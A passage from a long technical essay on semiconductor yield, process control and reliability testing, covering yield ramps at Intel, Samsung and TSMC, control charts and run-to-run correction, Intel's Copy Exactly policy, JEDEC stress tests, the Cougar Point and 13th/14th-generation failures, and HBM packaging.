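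The cost figures are roughly consistent with relative growth too. If yield alone had halved the cost of Panther Lake between January and July, yield would have doubled in seven months, or grown by about 10% a month. Intel also credited shorter cycle times and larger factory scale, so yield may have grown more slowly. But only part of the processor is made on 18A, and if the other parts cost as much as before, the cost of the 18A die must have fallen by more than half.

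Samsung's yield reportedly rose from 30% to 60% in about 15 months, an average gain of 2 percentage points a month, or 4.7% a month in relative terms. An industry average of 7 points a month therefore looks implausible, although one company's ramp is not enough to rule it out. Intel's figure more likely refers to relative growth, but the company has not confirmed this.

Neither reading can describe a whole ramp. A yield of 70% that kept growing by 7% a month would pass 100% in less than six months. In the exponential model, the yield of a die of area A grows each month by a fraction of about

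A·(D(t) − D∞)/τ

With the values in the table, the yield of a 1 cm² die improves by about 11% a month at the start and 2.5% a month after a year. After a year, the yield of an 8 cm² die is much lower but still improves by about 20% a month. An "industry average" of 7% is therefore hard to interpret without the die size and the stage of the ramp. Pitzer gave neither, nor the data behind the average.

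### Does volume or engineering lower the defect density?

One explanation for these curves is learning by doing, in which a factory gets better simply by making more. In a common version of the model, each doubling of total production cuts D0 by the same percentage:

D(N) = D1·N^(−b)

N is the total number of wafers produced so far, divided by the total when D0 was D1, and b sets the speed of learning. If each doubling of N cuts D0 by 20%, b is 0.32. In a factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month, D0 falls from 1 per cm² after the first month to 0.8 after the second and 0.64 after the fourth, but doesn't reach 0.41 until after the sixteenth. Each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so this model also gives a steep fall and a slow tail. We therefore can't tell from the shape of a ramp whether production volume or engineering work caused the improvement.

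*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994) noted that good evidence on learning by doing was scarce in the early 1990s. Hatch and Mowery (1998) examined how chip factories introduced new processes and how their yields improved in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They concluded that the learning curve came from deliberate work to raise yield and cut costs, rather than being an incidental result of production volume.

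They also found statistically significant links between better performance on new processes and three arrangements: dedicated development facilities, short distances between development and manufacturing, and identical equipment at both sites. These arrangements helped partly because some knowledge is lost when a process moves to another factory. The study compared real factories rather than running controlled experiments, so well-run companies may have had both better arrangements and faster learning for other reasons.

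Their most direct evidence that volume alone is not enough to improve yields comes from processes already in production. When a factory introduced a new process, engineers moved off the existing ones to debug it, and learning on the existing processes suffered. If running wafers were enough, yields on those processes should have kept improving as before. Samsung may face a similar choice now. 鲍 reports that, according to ChosunBiz's sources, the company was concentrating its engineers on power use and heat while also preparing a second version of its 2 nm process. That could slow further yield gains on the first version, though no figures show this yet.

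Four of the companies in Leachman's survey were already producing in volume, but they had not learned from their many wafers that using different exposure machines for a wafer's critical layers caused yield loss.

TSMC, in contrast, credits production volume and product variety for faster improvement in D0. It told customers that N2 had attracted more new designs, including phone and high-performance chips, than earlier processes had at the same stage. Variety helps because each layout has different shapes, which can expose different weak spots. If one product fails and another made with the same tools does not, engineers can look for the cause in the layout. But TSMC also markets its large volume and broad customer base as an advantage, and its chart doesn't separate their effect from that of more engineers or better tools. N2's D0 already compared well with that of earlier processes before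 mass production, so high volume on N2 itself can't explain its early lead.

Intel's next process, 14A, also suggests that defect density can fall quickly early on without high volume. Zinsner said its defect density was dropping faster than expected, with performance Intel had not seen since its 22 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. Risk production of 14A isn't due until the second half of 2027. A likely reason, given by Pitzer, is that 14A uses the second generation of both Intel's gate-all-around transistors and its backside power delivery, while 18A introduced both at once. Intel also simplified the sequence of steps. Volume may still have helped indirectly, because engineers working on 14A could have learned from the growing number of 18A wafers.

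Production volume becomes more useful as the remaining faults become rarer. Suppose a wafer holds 500 dies and engineers need 30 failed dies to recognise a pattern. A fault that ruins one die in ten gives them 50 examples on a single wafer, but one that ruins one die in 10,000 requires about 600 wafers. A development line starting 50 wafers a week would take twelve weeks to start that many, while a factory starting 20,000 a month would take less than a day.

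Starting more wafers gives engineers more failed dies to study, but it doesn't shorten the cycle time. A factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes four months to finish each one has 80,000 in progress at once. If the final test reveals a fault in an early step, nearly all of those wafers already have it. Doubling the starts would also double the number of wafers exposed to the fault.

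## Holding a process steady and copying it to other factories

A process with a high yield can fail a week later even though nobody has changed a setting. Parts of an etch chamber wear, and deposits build up on its walls between cleanings. A new batch of gas or resist may contain an impurity that earlier batches lacked. Chambers of the same model also give slightly different results because their valves, sensors and worn parts differ. At Intel, even the length of a hose that cooled an electrode once had a catastrophic effect.

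Berglund (1999), in *Particle control or process control?*, cites a Berkeley study of chip factories around the world in which those with the strictest process control tended to have higher yields than those that concentrated on removing particles. Berglund suggests that some factories blame particles for losses that poorly controlled steps cause, and that steadier measurements make real faults easier to spot. However, the article gives no figures, and the factories with strict control may have had other advantages.

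### Control charts and false alarms

After many of the process steps, the factory measures a few wafers and plots a result such as film thickness on a control chart. The chart has an upper and a lower limit, usually three standard deviations from the average. A point outside the limits triggers an alarm, and engineers may stop the tool to look for a cause.

If a steady process follows a bell curve, about one measurement in 370 falls outside the limits by chance. A factory that plots 10,000 measurements a day would get 27 false alarms a day. Wider limits would reduce these alarms but make real faults slower to detect, and detection is already slow when a shift is small. If the average moves by one standard deviation, only one point in 44 falls outside the limits.

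Engineers can add rules that respond to patterns, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the average. With the four rules most often used together, a shift of one standard deviation sets off an alarm after about nine measurements instead of 44. But a steady process then gives a false alarm about every 92 measurements, which in this factory means roughly 110 false alarms a day.

### Sensors that detect tool faults

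Factories measure only a sample of wafers, but sensors in the tools record pressure, gas flow, power and temperature for every wafer. Fault-detection software compares these readings with those from earlier good wafers and can stop a tool before it processes the next wafer.

Checking each sensor separately can miss a fault. Suppose that a heater's power and the temperature normally rise and fall together, with a correlation ρ of 0.9. Let x and y be their distances from average, in standard deviations. The software can combine them into one number:

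d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

d² is 4.2 if the power and temperature are both two standard deviations high, but 80 if the power is two standard deviations high and the temperature is two low. A limit of 11.8 gives the same false-alarm rate as a three-standard-deviation chart, so only the second case triggers an alarm. Separate charts for power and temperature would miss that case because each reading is within its own limits.

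Machine learning extends process monitoring to hundreds of sensors. Engineers also train models that use a tool's sensor readings to estimate properties such as film thickness on wafers that nobody measures. They still need real measurements to correct the models, especially after maintenance, when the same readings may correspond to a different thickness.

According to Baudin's *Quality and Me (Part I)*, TSMC advertises AI, machine learning and advanced process control as the basis of its yield improvement. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei mentioned productivity gains of 1% or 2% from using AI in TSMC's factories. He didn't say how much of that came from process control.

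### Matching chambers

A large factory runs the same recipe in many chambers. If a wafer goes through 50 steps and each step can run in any of four chambers, there are about 10³⁰ routes through the factory. Engineers can't test every route, so they try to make the chambers interchangeable.

Engineers first calibrate the sensors, because two gauges can give the same reading at different pressures. They then compare sensor readings during a recipe, and finally the results on wafers. Finding small differences takes many wafers, as it does in a split lot.

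When two chambers differ, an engineer can replace a part or slightly change one chamber's recipe. Changing the recipe is faster but may correct only the measured result. If holes come out too shallow because a chamber is too cool, a longer etch restores the depth, but the slope of the walls may still be wrong.

A factory can also avoid the problem by sending each wafer through the same machine for all its critical layers, which helped most of the companies in Leachman's survey. Wafers then have to wait for that machine even when another is free.

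### Correcting from one run to the next

Some drift is normal, and engineers can correct for it between cleanings. In run-to-run control, software uses measurements from recent wafers to adjust the recipe for the next ones.

Suppose an etch should remove 100 nm. The software starts with an estimated etch rate of 2.00 nm per second and sets the time to 50 seconds. Deposits then slow the etch by 0.02 nm per second with every lot. After each lot, the software divides the measured depth by the time to get the actual rate, and updates its estimate with a weighted average:

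new estimate = λ × measured rate + (1 − λ) × old estimate

The next etch time is 100 nm divided by the new estimate of the etch rate. The weight λ, here 0.5, determines how strongly the latest measurement counts.

| Lot | Actual rate (nm/s) | Estimate used (nm/s) | Etch time (s) | Depth (nm) | Depth without correction (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.000 | 50.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.990 | 50.3 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
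| 3 | 1.94 | 1.975 | 50.6 | 98.2 | 97.0 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.958 | 51.1 | 98.1 | 96.0 |
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.939 | 51.6 | 98.0 | 95.0 |

After ten lots, the corrected etch is about 2 nm too shallow, compared with 10 nm without correction. Some error remains because the estimated rate always lags behind the actual rate. With a steady drift, the gap between the two rates settles at the drift per lot divided by λ, which is 0.04 nm per second here.

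A larger λ would reduce the gap, but the software would react more to measurement errors. If the errors are independent from lot to lot, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of a single measurement. This ratio is 58% for a λ of 0.5 and 33% for a λ of 0.2, but lowering λ to 0.2 would widen the gap to 0.10 nm per second. Engineers can remove most of the gap by having the software also estimate the drift and add it to the forecast.

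The software also has to account for maintenance. If a cleaning after lot 10 restores the etch rate to 2.00, the old estimate of 1.82 would make the next etch 110 nm deep. The correction can also hide a failing part, because it keeps the depth close to target while the longer etch wears away more of the mask. Factories therefore limit how far the software may change a recipe before an engineer has to investigate.

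### A bad batch of resist at TSMC

These controls can all miss a problem that no sensor or measurement covers. On 19 January 2019, TSMC discovered that a batch of resist had contaminated wafers at a factory in Taiwan, according to its annual report. The company disclosed the problem nine days later. Customers thought to be affected at the time included NVIDIA and Huawei (see Shilov (2019), *TSMC Chip Yields Hit By Bad Chemical Batch*, for an early account).

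In a statement that February, TSMC (2019) traced the contamination to a component of the resist that had been treated abnormally, creating a foreign polymer. The polymer affected wafers on the 12 and 16 nm processes at Fab 14B. TSMC noticed the problem only later, when yields deviated from normal.

Late detection is costly because one resist can reach many wafers quickly. Suppose a factory has 40,000 wafers in progress, each wafer takes 60 days to finish, and 20 evenly spaced layers use the same resist. Each wafer then gets a coat of that resist about once every three days. If every coating machine used a bad batch, it would reach about 13,000 wafers on the first day and all 40,000 by the end of the third. TSMC hasn't said how many layers used the resist or how long the bad batch was in use.

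Media reports put the number of scrapped wafers between 10,000 and 30,000, but TSMC confirmed neither figure, according to AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident*. Both are probably too low, because TSMC expected the incident to cut first-quarter revenue by about $550 million. Wafers of that generation sold for roughly $4,000, so a loss of that size would correspond to about 140,000 wafers.

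TSMC expected to replace the wafers in the second quarter and recover about the same amount of revenue, so most of the sales were only delayed. Its annual report records an estimated loss of NT$3.4 billion, or about $110 million. Afterwards the company tightened its checks on incoming materials and inspected more wafers during production.

### Copying a factory in every detail

A company that wants more output than one factory can provide has to make the same process work in another. Until the early 1990s, Intel's factories changed equipment and recipes when they received a new process. With Intel's 1-micron process, the second and third factories spent months catching up with the first and largely repeated its learning. With the next process, the factories took about a year to reach equal yields.

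For its 0.5-micron process, Intel adopted a rule called Copy Exactly. A new factory had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them, unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. Engineers compared the factories at four levels: the inputs to each tool (gases, temperatures and power), the result of each step, the electrical test structures and the finished chips. If something didn't match, they had to find the cause instead of adjusting a recipe to compensate. When engineers later improved the process, all the sites adopted the change at about the same time.

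Intel reported that two new factories matched the development line's yield from the start. Copying also made faults easier to trace. When one factory had a subtle problem with its metal wires, engineers had only a few differences to check, and within a week they found a typing error in a recipe. These are Intel's own results, and other things changed between generations, so copying may not explain all of the improvement.

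David Mowery, an economist at Berkeley, argued in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) that this practice shows that engineers don't fully understand the process. If they knew that a pipe's length made no difference, they would not need to copy it. Better simulation could shorten the list of things to copy, but only if it covered details as small as a cooling hose.

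### What gets lost in a transfer

Copying equipment doesn't transfer everything that engineers have learned. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery found that the knowledge lost in a transfer is specific to the place where the company developed the process. For example, an engineer may know that a certain chamber needs extra cleaning after a certain product, but that doesn't help in a factory with different chambers.

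*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) compares two chipmakers under invented names. One, called "Multiplex Electronics", developed each process in a factory large enough for early commercial production. Before a transfer, engineers from the receiving factory spent six months to a year there and took home a binder of specifications and known failure patterns. The first factory kept running the process for at least another year so that the second had something to compare with. The company took about six years to fully implement its policy of duplicating equipment.

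About 90% of the steps in the process at "Supreme Technologies" were new, compared with a more usual 50% to 55%. Less than six months before the transfer began, the company switched to a receiving factory that used wafers of a different diameter. The project ran about a year late, but much of the delay arose during development, before any transfer. The two companies also made different products, so the comparison can't show how much each practice contributed.

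A poor transfer can have lasting effects. In the data Appleyard and colleagues examined, factories that started a process with a very high defect density found it hard to catch up with those that started with a low one, especially on the most advanced processes.

### Arizona and the start of N2

TSMC's first factory in Arizona is a recent test of copying a process over a long distance. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the factory's early yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. Its source was a person who had heard Rick Cassidy, president of TSMC's US division, give the figure in a webinar. In January 2026, Wei said that Arizona's "yield or defect density is almost equal to Taiwan".

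Wei's statement is better evidence that the yields were equal than that the American factory was ahead. Neither executive gave a die size, and a die about a fifth smaller could account for the difference between 80% and 84%. Both had reason to make the factory look good, but together their statements are reasonable evidence that TSMC moved a mature process to another continent without a large loss of yield.

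The transfer was still slow and expensive. TSMC announced the project in 2020 and says high-volume production began in the last quarter of 2024. By July 2026 the factory was contributing to profits (Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). But TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next several years, so a copied factory can match the original's yield and still have higher costs.

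TSMC began volume production of N2 in late 2025 at both Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, in Taiwan, rather than waiting for the process to mature at one site first. In October 2026, it reported that several sections of both sites were increasing output and that it expected to more than double the N2 family's annual capacity in 2027. It described the yield as good but published no figures for either site, so outsiders can't tell whether one site's yield lagged behind the other's.

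Starting a process at two sites gives engineers more wafers to learn from, and a fault that appears at only one site probably has a local cause. But a mistake in the shared recipe affects both sites.

### Building more or developing something new

A company that copies a working process avoids most of the development time and much of the uncertainty about yield, but it still needs a building, tools and trained people. Wei said a new factory takes two to three years to build, while TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14, build the capacity and ramp production. TSMC can add some capacity sooner by converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to 3 nm production and getting more wafers from existing factories.

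In the short term, the older process can also produce more working chips per wafer. TSMC expects A14 to fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area than N2. If that means 20% more dies per wafer and N2 yields 90%, A14 must yield more than 75% to produce more working dies. A14's larger benefit is lower power use, which TSMC expects to fall by 25% to 30% at the same speed.

Only a company with a mature process and a factory running it can copy that process to other factories. Rapidus started with neither, because IBM never ran the process in volume.

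## Qualifying chips for years of use by stress testing

A chip that works when it leaves the factory can fail after months or years, because current, voltage and heat slowly damage its wires and transistors. Typical product lifetimes are five years for phones, ten for computers and twenty for cars (Sapatnekar, 2026, *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems*). Companies can't wait that long to sell chips from a new process, so engineers run sample chips hotter than customers will, and often at a higher voltage or current, to make damage build up faster. They use a formula for each kind of damage to convert hours of testing into years of use.

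### How heat speeds up ageing

Many kinds of damage occur when atoms or charges get over an energy barrier. The height of the barrier is the activation energy, Ea. Heat makes such events more frequent, and engineers calculate by how much with the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration factor = exp[(Ea/k) × (1/T(use) − 1/T(test))]

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The table compares a test at 125 °C with use at 55 °C.

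| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Use represented by 1,000 hours of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 eV | 12 | 1.4 years |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 1.0 eV | 500 | 57 years |

The same six weeks in an oven can therefore represent less than two years of use or more than fifty. Engineers measure the activation energy by testing at several temperatures and comparing how quickly parts fail. If their value is off by 0.2 eV, a test they believe represents nine years of use can represent only three.

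### The standard life test

Most chipmakers follow rules from JEDEC, the industry's standards body. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018) calls for 77 parts from each of three nonconsecutive lots. The parts run for 1,000 hours at 125 °C or more and at least the maximum rated voltage, and none may fail. The 2022 edition replaced these rules, and the 2025 edition is now current, so anyone planning a qualification should check the sample sizes there.

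If the failure rate λ is constant, the chance of seeing no failures in a total of H hours is exp(−λH). At 60% confidence, the upper limit on λ is the rate at which that chance falls to 40%:

λ = −ln(0.4)/H = 0.916/H

With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, testing 231 parts for 1,000 hours represents 17.9 million hours of use. At 60% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 51 failures per billion hours. At that rate, 0.4% of chips would fail in ten years, and a data centre with 100,000 of them would lose one about every eight days. The true rate may be much lower, but 231 parts are too few to establish that. The limit rises to 128 at 90% confidence, or to 177 at 60% confidence if the activation energy is 0.5 eV.

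NASA (2023) points out in a talk on life tests that engineers need to remember or verify the assumption of a constant failure rate. This assumption does not hold for wear-out, which becomes more common with age. If every chip had a wire that broke after ten years, all 231 parts could pass a test that represents 8.9 years. JEDEC warns that passing does not necessarily demonstrate the lifetime a particular use requires.

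A company also tests many more parts for 48 to 168 hours to find chips that fail in their first months. It must test 9,163 parts without a failure to show, at 60% confidence, that fewer than 100 chips per million fail early. Other tests expose packages to humidity and to repeated heating and cooling.

Under the 2018 rules, a redesigned chip from an already qualified family needs only one lot, and a company may test a third of the usual number of parts if they are unique and expensive. Testing 77 parts instead of 231 raises the upper limit on the failure rate, at 60% confidence, from 51 to 153 failures per billion hours.

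### Metal atoms moved by current

Electrons flowing through a wire push some of its metal atoms along with them. This is electromigration. A void can open at the end where the electrons enter, and the wire's resistance rises. Engineers typically count a single wire as failed after a 10% rise. They estimate the median lifetime with Black's equation, from 1969:

t₅₀ = (A/jⁿ) × exp(Ea/kT)

Here j is the current density (current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area), T is the temperature, and engineers fit A, n and Ea to test results. For copper, *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (Babu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an n of 1 to 2 and an activation energy Ea of 0.8 to 1.2 eV.

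Suppose test wires have a median life of 10 hours at 300 °C and five times the normal current. With an activation energy of 0.9 eV, their median life at 105 °C and normal current is 69 years if the current exponent n is 1 and 344 years if n is 2. A ten-year product needs a median far longer than ten years because a chip has a huge number of wires and very few may fail. Lifetimes usually follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their natural logarithms follow a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 0.4 and only one wire in a billion may fail within ten years, the median has to be about 110 years, so the wires pass if n is 2 but not if n is 1.

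Short wires can last indefinitely. The displaced atoms build up pressure at the far end, and in a short enough wire that pressure stops the movement before a void opens. Designers therefore allow more current in short wires.

Black's equation is less reliable for connected wire segments because it treats each one separately, even though the mechanical stress in one adds to the stress in the next. Sapatnekar cites measurements on two connected segments that carried different currents in the same direction. The segment nearer the source of electrons failed first, even when it carried the lower current.

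A wire's chemistry can also differ between test and use. *Solute-Aware Stochastic Korhonen Model of Electromigration in Wide vs Near-Bamboo Al-Cu Lines* (Dingari and Heskett, 2026) simulates aluminium wires containing a little copper, an older material still found in high-temperature electronics. About ten times as much copper dissolves in the aluminium at 300 °C as at 150 °C, and only dissolved copper moves in the model. Black's equation, fitted to simulated results at 250 to 300 °C, overestimated the time until a void forms at 150 °C by a factor of up to 2.33. The fitted current exponent, n, stayed near 2, so it did not reveal the error.

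### Breakdown of the insulator

The thin insulator under a transistor's gate wears out under voltage. Defects form in it at random until enough of them line up to let current through. The current heats the spot, which creates more defects, and eventually the insulator fails completely.

Babu and colleagues describe four laws that engineers use to predict when this happens. In one, lifetime falls exponentially as the electric field rises. In another, common for the thinnest gate insulators, it falls as a power of the voltage. The other two use the inverse and the square root of the field. The laws can agree closely on test results and still disagree about normal use. For example, suppose an insulator lasts 1 hour at 1.6 V and 100 hours at 1.4 V:

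| Voltage | Lifetime by the power law | Lifetime by the exponential law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 V | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1.4 V | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 1.3 V | 1,290 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 1.2 V | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.0 V | 1,250 years | 114 years |

Both laws fit the two measurements exactly, but their predictions at 1.0 V differ by a factor of 11. Good evidence supports the power law in thin gate insulators. *Current Overview of Statistical Fiber Bundles Model* (2021) cites earlier work in which the power law held over 12 orders of magnitude.

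Voltage and heat also interact. *Unifying Field and Temperature Acceleration in Semiconductor Device Reliability Through Entropic Kinetics* notes that the measured activation energy of breakdown falls as the electrical stress rises. So engineers who measure the effect of heat at a high test voltage can't assume it will be the same at the normal voltage.

### Drifting transistors

A transistor's threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which it switches on. While the transistor is on, defects in and around the gate insulator trap charge, which shifts the threshold and slows the circuit. When it switches off, some of the charge escapes and part of the shift disappears. Engineers call this bias temperature instability and commonly describe the shift under constant voltage as

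shift = B × V^Γ × exp(−Ea/kT) × tⁿ

where V is the gate voltage, t is time, and B and Γ are constants for the process. Babu and colleagues give n as about 0.17. Fast-moving "hot" electrons also damage the insulator, and the resulting drift has an n between 0.3 and 0.7.

Engineers can measure the shift during the test and extend the curve instead of waiting for failures. But a small error in the exponent n changes the predicted lifetime a lot. If the shift is 20 millivolts after 1,000 hours and the circuit can tolerate 50, the predicted lifetime is 25 years when n is 0.17 and 4.5 years when n is 0.25.

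The way engineers extend the curve also affects the predicted lifetime. *Power-Law Reliability Plotting for Microelectronics* compares two treatments of the time axis for drift in 28 nm transistors and finds that the predicted lifetimes differ by a factor of 200.

### Why more stress is not always better

A hotter test is faster, but heat speeds up different kinds of damage by different amounts, so engineers can't simply raise the temperature until ten years of use fit into a day. For example, a chip might have one weakness that would cause failure after 5 years of use, with an activation energy of 0.4 eV, and another that would cause failure after 50 years, with an activation energy of 1.0 eV. At 125 °C, the first would cause failure after about 3,650 hours and the second after about 875. A 1,000-hour test would therefore reject the chip for a fault that customers would never see. If engineers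 fixed that fault, the chip would pass the test but still fail after five years of use.

High stress can also cause damage that never occurs in normal use. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) describes tests of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two currents. At the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, the diodes degraded in a new way. Engineers had to exclude those results because including them gave physically impossible estimates of life in normal use. The paper also mentions a company that spent heavily on removing a fault that only the test could produce.

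JEDEC warns that very hot storage tests can create voids where two metals meet. It also warns that temperatures above 180 °C can hide a fault by suppressing stress migration, in which mechanical stress moves atoms and opens voids in wires.

Escobar and Meeker cite Ralph Evans, who considered an acceleration factor of 10 reasonable but thought much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". The standard life test assumes a factor of 78, based on an activation energy of 0.7 eV. A factor that large is easier to defend for damage that engineers have measured at many temperatures than for a new material tested at two or three.

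### Faster tests on the wafer

For a new process, JEDEC requires companies to have separate data on each main wear-out mechanism. Engineers get much of it from test structures on the wafer, such as a single long wire or a patch of gate insulator. Because each structure isolates one kind of damage, engineers can stress it far harder than a finished chip and often get results within hours. Sapatnekar describes small heaters that bring adjacent test wires to more than 300 °C without also ageing the transistors that supply the current.

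These test structures are much smaller than the circuits they represent. If one patch of insulator in a million would break down within ten years, about 63% of chips with a million times the insulator area of a patch would have at least one breakdown in that time. Engineers can test only a limited number of patches, so they have to estimate the rare early failures from the typical ones. Tests on a straight wire also miss the interaction between connected segments, and tests on a bare wafer miss the stress that a package puts on a chip.

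Wafer tests can show how much voltage a transistor withstands, but not whether every circuit in a product stays within that limit. In two expensive cases at Intel, circuits exceeded it.

### Cougar Point, 2011

Cougar Point was an Intel chipset, a chip that connects a PC's processor to its drives and other devices. It had four slower drive ports and two faster ones. On 31 January 2011, about three weeks after launch, Intel announced that the slower ports could stop working over time.

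Intel's Steve Smith explained the cause to Shimpi (2011) in *The Source of Intel's Cougar Point SATA Bug*. One transistor in the circuit that timed the four slower ports had a very thin gate insulator, and the design applied too high a voltage to it. More current leaked through than intended, and in some chips the leak grew until the ports failed. The two faster ports had their own timing circuit and were safe. The transistor was left over from an earlier design and had no function.

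Intel had introduced the fault in a late revision of the chipset, and only that revision reached customers. Smith called it an oversight but would not elaborate, so the reason the tests missed it is not public. However, a fault like this could get through a standard test. Intel expected at least 5% of chipsets to have a port failure within three years. If the activation energy were 0.4 eV, the test would represent 1.4 years of use, and if the number of failures grew with the cube of time, about 0.5% of chipsets would fail in that period. A test of one lot of 77 parts would then find no failures about 69% of the time. At 0.7 eV, most of the parts would fail during the test, so it would reveal the fault.

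Intel found the fault through extended testing in a heated chamber at raised voltage. By then it had shipped about 8 million chipsets, and it set aside $700 million for repairs and replacements. To fix the fault, engineers only had to change a metal layer to cut off the voltage to the unused transistor. Intel expected to ship corrected chips in late February and to be back at full production by April, according to eWeek's *Intel Chipset Design Flaw for 'Sandy Bridge' Chips Will Cost Time, Money*.

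### Intel's 13th and 14th generation processors, 2024

Some of Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors became unstable after a period of normal use. Intel traced the fault to a circuit that distributes the clock signal, the regular pulse that keeps a processor's parts in step. Hannaford's *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update* explains that this circuit is especially vulnerable to ageing at high voltage and temperature. Ageing can change the proportion of each cycle during which the signal is high. The affected processors then need a higher minimum voltage to work, and crash without it.

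Hannaford lists four causes of the excess stress. Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel recommended. The other three causes involved software, mainly microcode, the low-level code built into a processor. One algorithm let some processors run at high speed while they were already hot. Another requested high voltages too often and for too long. The last fault raised the voltage even when a computer was idle or lightly loaded.

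The tests probably missed this because a life test usually applies a voltage chosen in advance, such as the datasheet maximum. It would not include voltages that the processor requested because of a software error, or motherboard settings that exceeded Intel's guidance. Finding the fault before sale would have required long tests of complete computers, including idle ones, with the voltage at each processor recorded throughout.

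Even a slightly excessive voltage can use up a large safety margin. Under the power law from the insulator example, a voltage 10% too high shortens life by a factor of 27. Hannaford doesn't say whether insulator breakdown or another kind of wear damaged the clock circuit, so the figure for these processors may differ.

Intel found the voltage problem by analysing processors that customers had returned (Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors*). The search took more than half a year, according to heise online's *Defective Raptor Lake CPUs*. Intel released microcode updates from June 2024, including one in August to limit voltage requests above 1.55 volts. Intel described the August update as prevention for processors that were still stable, as it couldn't repair ageing that had already happened.

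### What models can replace

Companies already skip some stress testing when a mechanism is familiar and the process has not changed. JEDEC lets them use wear-out data from the same process family instead of repeating the measurements for each new chip. Models are most useful here for applying known limits to a new layout. Software could have flagged the overloaded Cougar Point transistor without a stress test if it had checked unused circuits and used the right voltage limit.

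Researchers have fast models of electromigration that calculate how stress builds up across connected wires. Sapatnekar reports that these models have not yet moved from research into practice, and that few researchers have calibrated them with measurements. Computing time is no longer the main obstacle, so additional test data would help more than faster computers or machine-learned approximations.

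Transistor drift is harder to model because the gate insulator has no regular crystal structure, so each defect has different surroundings. Many existing models give a defect two or four possible states. In *RASP*, Guo, Huang and Chen (2026) present software that includes every state found by quantum-mechanical calculation. For a missing oxygen atom in silicon dioxide, it includes four uncharged arrangements and seven positively charged ones. The same group found earlier that simpler models can leave out important states and lead engineers to attribute the drift to the wrong defect. Even with a complete list of states, engineers still have to measure how many defects a particular factory's film contains.

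Adding physical detail to lifetime models has not yet settled how long chips will last. *A Thermodynamic Framework for Reliability Kinetics* observes that competing physical explanations of the same damage often predict substantially different lifetimes, while simple fitted laws such as Black's equation have stayed in use across generations of chips.

New materials are the hardest to qualify. *Time Dependent Dielectric Breakdown in Copper Low-k Interconnects*, a 2012 review, lists eight competing models of breakdown in the low-k insulators between copper wires. Each had supporting data, but none could predict lifetimes at normal voltages for a wide range of these materials.

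When two laws fit the same measurements, more computing alone can't show which is right. Engineers could test the insulator in the earlier table at 1.3 V, where the two laws predict lifetimes of 1,000 and 1,290 hours, but normal variation between samples could easily hide that difference in a small test. At 1.2 V the predictions differ by a factor of two, but the test would take more than a year. A better model could shorten the wait if it also predicted something engineers can measure sooner, such as how leakage rises before the insulator breaks down.

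## Yield in stacked memory and advanced packages

An AI accelerator is a package that holds several dies close together so that they work as one. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If each stack has 12 memory dies on a base die, the package contains 106 dies. About 90% of the silicon in such a package is memory, according to Fireside Alpha (2026). One bad die or a few bad joints can ruin the whole package, so companies lose part of their output during assembly even when the yield of each die is high.

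### From memory wafer to accelerator

The memory dies are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, with added vertical copper wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs) that run from one face of the die to the other. To make the TSVs, the factory etches deep holes into the silicon, fills them with copper, fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, and grinds down the back until the copper shows. The factory also adds tiny metal contacts with solder, called bumps, to both faces and cuts the wafer into dies.

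TSVs take up space on a memory die. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that an ordinary SK hynix DDR4 die stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, while the company's HBM3 die stores 0.16. An HBM3 die of the same capacity is therefore 85% larger and picks up more defects.

The memory maker stacks the memory dies on the base die, which exchanges data with the processor, and fills the gaps between the dies with an insulating material. A packaging company then sets the stacks beside the processor dies on an interposer, a thin base with very fine wiring. An HBM3E stack needs more than 1,000 wires to the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board. HBM4, the next generation, has 2,048 data connections (Sean (2026)). The packaging company then mounts the interposer on a larger base called the substrate. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS, short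 for chip on wafer on substrate (SK hynix (2026)).

### What goes wrong at each stage

If copper closes the top of a through-silicon via (TSV) before the bottom fills, it leaves a void that weakens or breaks the connection. Some TSVs are less than 3 micrometres wide and more than ten times as deep as they are wide. Applied Materials' *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* explains that uneven spacing between features distorts the current that deposits the copper, so some places fill faster than others. The company sells a tool that adjusts the electric field to compensate.

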